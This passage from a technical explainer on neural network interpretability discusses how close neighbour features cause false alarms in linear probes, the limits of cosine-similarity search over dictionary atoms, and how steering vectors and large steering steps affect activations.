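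Close neighbours do cause errors. If another feature is equally common and has a cosine of 0.9 with the target, it produces a reading of 0.9 on the target's atom, so the same threshold gives about one false alarm for every correct detection. A probe orthogonal to the neighbour does not respond to it, but must be 2.3 times as long to keep the target's reading at 1. This increases the noise by the same factor, giving about 65 false alarms for each correct detection at a threshold of 0.5.

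A non-linear rule does much better. It can first check whether either feature is active and then compare the two readings. When exactly one is active, the comparison picks the wrong one less than 2% of the time. For features in a tight cluster, researchers should therefore test a small non-linear probe before concluding that the network cannot distinguish them.

### Searching by cosine similarity

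Ranking atoms by absolute cosine would recover the opposite atoms that an ordinary search ranks last, such as "black shirt" in a search for "white shirt". But it would also bring in unrelated atoms that happen to point the opposite way.

Searches that compare activations by cosine can also miss what two inputs have in common. Suppose one direction represents the presence of a shirt and another its colour, from black at −1 to white at 1. A white shirt is then (1, 1) and a black shirt (1, −1), so their cosine is zero, the same as for a shirt and a patch of sky. A grey shirt has a cosine of 0.71 with both. Comparing the shirt and colour coefficients separately would show that the black and white examples are both shirts and differ only in colour.

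### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of an atom to an activation to change what the network does. Adding 10 units of an atom raises the reading of a neighbour with cosine similarity 0.9 by 9, but changes the reading of a typical random atom by only about 0.36. A few close neighbours can therefore matter more than thousands of small overlaps, whose effects a later threshold may remove.

Steering can use a direction that leaves a chosen neighbour's reading unchanged. If the target and neighbour have a cosine of 0.9, however, the steering vector must be 2.3 times as long to have the same effect on the target, so it moves the activation further and may disturb other features more. Opposite atoms are easier to handle if they are two poles of one feature. Adding "white shirt" to a patch of black shirt first reduces the black and then adds white, so a small push may produce grey.

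A larger steering step may not simply strengthen the feature. In Fel and colleagues' alternative description, a concept is a bounded region of activation space, so a long enough step in any direction leaves it. Curved features have the same problem. If the months lie on a circle, January and April are at right angles. Adding three units of the April direction to a January activation of length 1 turns it by only 72° and makes it 3.2 times as long. Reaching April would also require removing the January component.

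Adding a steering vector ten times as long as the original activation would reduce the original content to about a tenth of its strength in many networks, because they divide the resulting activation by its size.

Large steps do not always cause visible damage. Miller and colleagues set the inserted latent to values from 10 to 500, and accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 60.1% and 65.8% at every value and penalty strength. But they had fine-tuned the model around the SAE, and the inserted names did not affect the answers. In an unmodified network, one could measure the distance from each steered activation to the nearest real one and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring real activations. If the steered activations are much farther away, a change in the output may reflect the network's response to an unfamiliar input rather than the atom's meaning.
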